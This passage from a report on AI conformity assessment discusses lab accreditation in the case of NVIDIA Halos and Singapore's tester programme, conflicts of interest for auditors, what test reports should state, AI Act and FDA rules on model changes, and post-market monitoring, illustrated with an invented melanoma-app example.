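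NVIDIA, whose chips and software run many robots and self-driving cars, has its own accredited laboratory, the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. It examines products that other companies build with NVIDIA's technology. The *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) from ANAB, the American accreditation body, shows that the lab is accredited to ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection, not to ISO/IEC 17025.

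The certificate lists documentation review as the laboratory's method of verifying conformity for every item. Many of the requirements come from NVIDIA's own safety manuals, which draw on international standards. For AI in safety-related functions, the main reference is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* explains that "Halos Certified" means NVIDIA's experts have reviewed and passed a product's design and documents, and that final certification by an outside agency is a separate assessment. A robot can therefore be labelled "Halos Certified" without the laboratory measuring how often the robot fails to detect a person.

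The accreditation classes the laboratory as Type C, a category for inspection bodies that can belong to an organisation with an interest in the items they inspect. ANAB (2026) calls its accreditation independent verification that the inspection programme is competent, consistent and impartial. "Independent" here describes ANAB, not the laboratory. NVIDIA has a reason to be strict, because a robot that uses its chips incorrectly and hurts someone would damage its reputation. But it also has a reason to be lenient, because it sells more chips when its partners' products reach the market.

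Such a review is still useful because NVIDIA's engineers know better than any outsider how their hardware can fail, and a company that has connected a safety component wrongly will want to find out before an outside certifier does. But the word "certified" is misleading, because in conformity assessment certification comes from an independent third party.

#### Singapore's programme for testing firms

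In May 2026 Singapore announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme, for companies that test applications built on generative AI. EDB (2026), the country's economic development agency, explained that businesses found it hard to choose an AI testing firm because there was no clear definition of a qualified one. The programme began on 14 October, when it accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

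AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the programme's launch, lists the criteria for accrediting testing firms. Assessors check the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as Singapore's starter kit for testing applications based on language models. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work, and at whether its declared business matches its capabilities. The firm must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts twelve months, compared with up to four years in the Netherlands. The shorter term makes sense because testing methods go out of date quickly.

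As with ISO/IEC 17025, recognition covers specific services. In AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), the head of the government agency behind the programme says that an accredited firm can't necessarily test every kind of AI system. The foundation adds that accreditation doesn't guarantee a tested system is safe, and that a firm's assessment doesn't cover later changes to the system.

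The programme is not state accreditation in the usual sense, although the AI Verify Foundation is a subsidiary of a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Singapore has a separate national accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, which accredits inspection bodies and laboratories, including some in information technology (Singapore Accreditation Council, *CAB Status Update*). The foundation wrote its own criteria instead of using ISO/IEC 17025, so international mutual recognition agreements don't cover its accreditations. A foreign authority may accept a report from one of the five firms, but it doesn't have to.

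The published criteria don't mention impartiality or proficiency tests either. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that a representative of the testing firm Asenion, speaking at an event in May, described accreditation as a way to prove competence, independence and a consistent process. Of these three, the criteria fit competence best. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, which helps a young industry grow but gives the foundation a stake in the success of the firms it judges.

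FIDO shows that a private scheme can become useful without state accreditation if it publishes exact limits and test procedures. Singapore's programme can't do the same yet, because a starter kit for language-model applications cannot specify one set of error rates that suits a legal search tool, a hospital chatbot and a bank. Its accreditation is probably best understood as a screening of suppliers. It saves a business from having to find out which firms have the skills, but the business still has to judge each test.

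### Who pays the assessor

Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. A certifier that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. This can matter even without bribery. In the invented study of three laboratories, honest differences in method alone gave the same app three different scores. If suppliers are free to choose, they will learn to go to the laboratory that gives the highest score, and the strictest one may go out of business.

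Defenders of the system point to its safeguards. The common template for EU product laws forbids notified bodies to tie the pay of managers and assessors to the number or results of their assessments, and the AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence. These rules matter to companies such as DEKRA, whose *EU AI Act Accreditation* page offers training as well as testing and certification. General courses on the law are usually acceptable, but advising a provider on how to fix its documentation and then approving that documentation would not be.

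Accreditation is meant to catch those who break such rules, but accreditation bodies also charge fees to the organisations they assess. In the EU, however, they don't compete with each other. Each country has a single national accreditation body, which works as a non-profit public authority, and the Dutch council normally refuses applicants from other European countries whose own body can serve them. A laboratory that dislikes its assessors therefore can't switch to another body. In the United States several accreditation bodies compete, so this protection is weaker there.

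An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way assessors are chosen and paid makes a large difference to how accurately they report. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for a random half of some 470 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. Measuring smoke is also simpler than assessing an AI system, where a lenient judgement is harder to prove wrong.

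Random assignment would also stop suppliers from seeking out the laboratory with the most favourable method. The AI Act instead lets most providers choose any notified body for an assessment under Annex VII. For systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, a public authority acts as the notified body. For other systems, a certification scheme could still have the provider pay but let an authority choose the laboratory. It could also have a random sample of tests repeated at other laboratories, which costs much less for frozen software than sending a second team to measure emissions from a chimney.

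## Reporting the result, and how long it stays valid

A second laboratory can repeat a test only if the first one wrote down everything that could affect the score. Most readers of a test report will never repeat the test, but they need to know whether the result applies to them. A clinic manager choosing an app, for example, wants to know whether the result applies to the clinic's own patients and phones. ISO/IEC 17025 covers both needs. Among other things, it requires laboratories to identify the item tested and the method, list any deviations from it, and state that the results relate only to the items tested.

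| Item | What to report | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact version, digital fingerprint, cut-off, other settings, hardware | Nobody can tell whether the result applies to the copy on sale |
| Application domain | Clinics, patients, cameras, exclusions, period | Buyers apply the result to patients it does not cover |
| Sampling | How the tester drew the cases, how many, with what weights, and who had seen them before | Selection or leakage may explain the score |
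| Reference answers | Who made the diagnoses, by which methods, and how often they disagreed | Wrong labels may explain the score |
| Method and deviations | Procedure, scoring script, repeated runs, excluded cases | A second laboratory gets a different score and cannot find out why |
| Result | Counts, percentages, uncertainty and its sources | A lucky result looks like a certain one |
| Decision rule | Requirement, pass mark, and when the parties agreed on them | Somebody may have chosen the pass mark after seeing the score |
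| What was not tested | Groups, uses and conditions without evidence | Readers take silence for a pass |

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance on updating AI in medical devices, has an appendix of questions that also works as a checklist for test reports. One question is whether the main analysis includes every patient or excludes those whose cases broke the protocol. Another is whether the device tends to be wrong on the same cases as an imperfect reference standard, because such errors go unnoticed and inflate the score.

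### A model statement and a misleading one

The left column of the table is a short public statement about the app, and the middle column is an advertisement based on the same test. All the figures are invented.

| Model statement | Misleading statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| An accredited laboratory tested version 4.2 of the app, with the cut-off at 0.30. | "Our certified AI | A laboratory's test is not a certificate, and the advertisement names no version. |
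| The app flagged 980 of 1,000 melanomas (98.0 percent), including 12 whose photographs it could not read. Allowing for chance and for differences between laboratories, its sensitivity is at least 95.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The pass mark, fixed beforehand, was 97.4 percent. | is 98 percent accurate | "Accurate" suggests the share of all answers that are right, which would be about 92 percent in these clinics. The uncertainty is missing. |
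| It cleared 1,840 of 2,000 other lesions (92.0 percent). In these clinics, about four in five flagged lesions are harmless. | | The advertisement leaves out false alarms. |
| Pathologists confirmed every melanoma by biopsy. For the other lesions, they relied on 600 biopsies and 1,400 follow-up examinations a year later. | at detecting skin cancer | The test covered melanoma, not other skin cancers. |
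| The result applies to adults whose lesions a family doctor photographs with one of two named phones and a dermoscope. | on your phone. | Patients may think that the app works at home. |
| Only 5 of the melanomas were on skin types V and VI, too few to support a claim. The laboratory did not test home use or other cameras. | Tested on 3,000 lesions." | The large total hides the small group. |

The AI Act's documentation rules are closer to the left column. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that providers must give the expected accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall. But those rules apply to the technical file, which patients don't see.

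### A batch of steel and a version of software

A steel mill makes many bars from one melt and pulls a few of them until they break. The certificate names the melt. It covers the untested bars because they have the same composition and went through the same process as the tested ones, but the next melt needs its own test.

Copies of a program are identical, so a test of one copy can cover all of them, provided they run on equivalent hardware. The certificate therefore names the version tested. A retrained version needs a new test, even if the maker changed only a small part of the training data.

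The steel certificate also stays valid longer. A bar's strength is a property of the bar and changes little in normal use, whereas the app's sensitivity also depends on the lesions it examines. The tester used a sample of lesions, and next year's lesions may be different. If the tester collects lesions only after the maker has frozen the version and then waits a year for follow-up, the version is already more than a year old when the report appears.

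### Why results expire

Changes to the model, such as retraining or a new cut-off, are the easiest cause to recognise.

The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. Clinics buy new phones, more elderly patients come in, or a new disease causes spots that look like melanoma. A well-known case is Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. In a 2014 paper in *Science*, David Lazer and three other researchers compared its estimates with figures the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had collected from doctors. Between August 2011 and September 2013 the estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2011–12 season it overshot by more than 50 percent. A simple forecast from the CDC's older figures had an average error about a third smaller.

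The researchers suspected that Google's changes to its search engine were partly responsible. Google had begun to suggest related searches, and to suggest possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, so more people may have searched for flu without having it. The researchers could not prove this because Google had not published the search terms it used. Some of the error was probably there from the start, since the developers had selected these terms from 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points.

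A third cause is a change in a component or at a supplier. A phone update may sharpen photographs differently, or a company may replace the language model behind a chatbot. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. The supplier of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may get worse although nobody has changed it.

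The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers on information, technical access and other assistance. It does not expressly mention notice of changes. A careful provider would add a notice requirement to the contract, along with the right to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

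### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online text, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with its current user. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined and documented them in advance.

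*Recital 128* sets a lower threshold because it includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Recitals only help to interpret a law, but under a strict reading, many routine updates could make a system count as a new product.

A new assessment does not always require repeating every test. Schnurr notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules exempts aspects that the modification does not affect. An engineer can often tell which aspects of a machine those are. Retraining can change a neural network's answer to any photograph, so a retrained app needs the full performance test again. A new screen layout might need only a trial with doctors.

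Some changes are hard to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, an employer uses the vendor's settings menu to lower the score that applicants need for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risks may change. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions. The old test result no longer applies once the cut-off has changed, however the change is legally classified.

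Later changes are judged against the initial assessment, so a provider can avoid reassessment by describing its planned changes very broadly. An assessor should accept a planned change only if the documentation also specifies a test for it and a limit on how far performance may fall.

The rule on substantial modification does not apply if only the system's surroundings change, because nobody has modified the system. Post-market monitoring has to cover such changes. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data, including data from the organisations that use the system, to identify any need for corrective action. The provider writes the monitoring plan, and the Act does not specify how far performance must fall before the provider has to test again.

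The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans. It now only has to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. That date is three months before the first high-risk requirements apply, so providers will have little time to collect baseline data.

### Changes agreed in advance with the FDA

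In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes each change, sets out how the manufacturer will retrain, test and release the new version, including the acceptance criteria for the tests, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer tests each change itself and needs no new submission if the change follows the plan and meets the criteria. The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps this structure.

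One of the agency's hypothetical examples resembles the melanoma app. A manufacturer has validated skin-lesion software for primary care with one camera, and its plan allows other devices whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The software performs statistically as well on two new smartphones as with the original camera, so the manufacturer can add them. A heat-sensing camera or a version for patients would need a new submission, because neither is in the plan.

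In another example, the manufacturer of a patient monitor retrains it to reduce false alarms and has to show that its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If each update were instead compared with the previous version and allowed to be one point worse, sensitivity could fall five points over five updates without any of them failing a test.

The American plan ties every planned change to a specific test, which makes it stricter in a useful way than the AI Act's exception for learning systems. But it mainly covers changes the manufacturer makes. For changes in the surroundings, the manufacturer should state under the guidance whether it has a plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why it doesn't need one.

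### Surveillance by certifiers

Certifiers of ordinary products often buy items in shops or take them from the factory and test them again. Buying another copy of the melanoma app would only confirm its version, so in surveillance of AI, testing on new cases matters more than obtaining new copies.

Kuch and Kirmes include surveillance and monitoring in the certification of a complete AI system, but note that AI-specific schemes still have to be developed. Without them, each certifier has to decide how often to retest and on how many cases. EU notified bodies may run tests during their periodic audits. Their certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses in Annex III, and an extension requires a reassessment. Reassessment catches changes that nobody noticed, but a melanoma app can get much worse in far less than five years.

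### What 200 melanomas a month can reveal

Suppose the app's maker checks a random sample of 200 confirmed melanomas every month. At the certified sensitivity of 98 percent, the app should miss about 4 of them. The maker investigates whenever the app misses 10 or more. The table gives the binomial probabilities for this invented example, assuming that the cases are independent and that sensitivity drops suddenly and stays at the new level.

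| True sensitivity | Expected misses per month | Chance of an alarm in a given month | Average time until an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (no change) | 4 | 0.7% | 11 years |
| 97% | 6 | 8% | 12 months |
| 96% | 8 | 28% | 3.6 months |
| 95% | 10 | 55% | 1.8 months |
| 93% | 14 | 90% | 1.1 months |

The check will probably detect a fall of five points in the first month, but a fall of one point would take a year on average to detect. Setting the alarm at 9 misses would shorten these times but cause a false alarm about every four years. To detect small falls, the maker can add up a whole year's results. An app at 98 percent would miss 66 or more of 2,400 melanomas in less than 1 percent of years, while an app at 97 percent would do so in about 78 percent of years.

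These figures are optimistic because they assume doctors find the melanomas the app missed as readily as the ones it flagged. In practice, patients soon see a dermatologist if the app flags a lesion, but not if it clears it. Suppose sensitivity falls to 93 percent but only half of the missed melanomas are ever diagnosed. The app then appears to find 96.4 percent of confirmed melanomas, and the monthly chance of an alarm drops from 90 to about 19 percent. Doctors may also take months to diagnose the missed melanomas they do find.

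The maker can reduce this bias by having dermatologists examine a random sample of cleared lesions. That is expensive, because at 93 percent sensitivity they would have to examine about 650 cleared lesions to find one missed melanoma.

The maker can watch for some warning signs without any diagnoses, by tracking the share of lesions flagged, the share of unreadable photographs and the phone models in use. The clinics photograph about 16,700 lesions a month, of which the app should flag 9.8 percent. With so many lesions, chance would rarely move that share by more than half a percentage point, so a shift of one point would stand out within a month. The shift could have a harmless cause, such as a campaign that brings in more worried patients with ordinary moles. It would therefore not prove that sensitivity has fallen, but it would be a reason to run a new test on confirmed cases.

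In its guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. Such a plan helps if an update caused the problem. If a new phone camera caused it, the earlier version may perform just as badly, and the manufacturer has to withdraw support for that phone until a retrained version has passed its own test.
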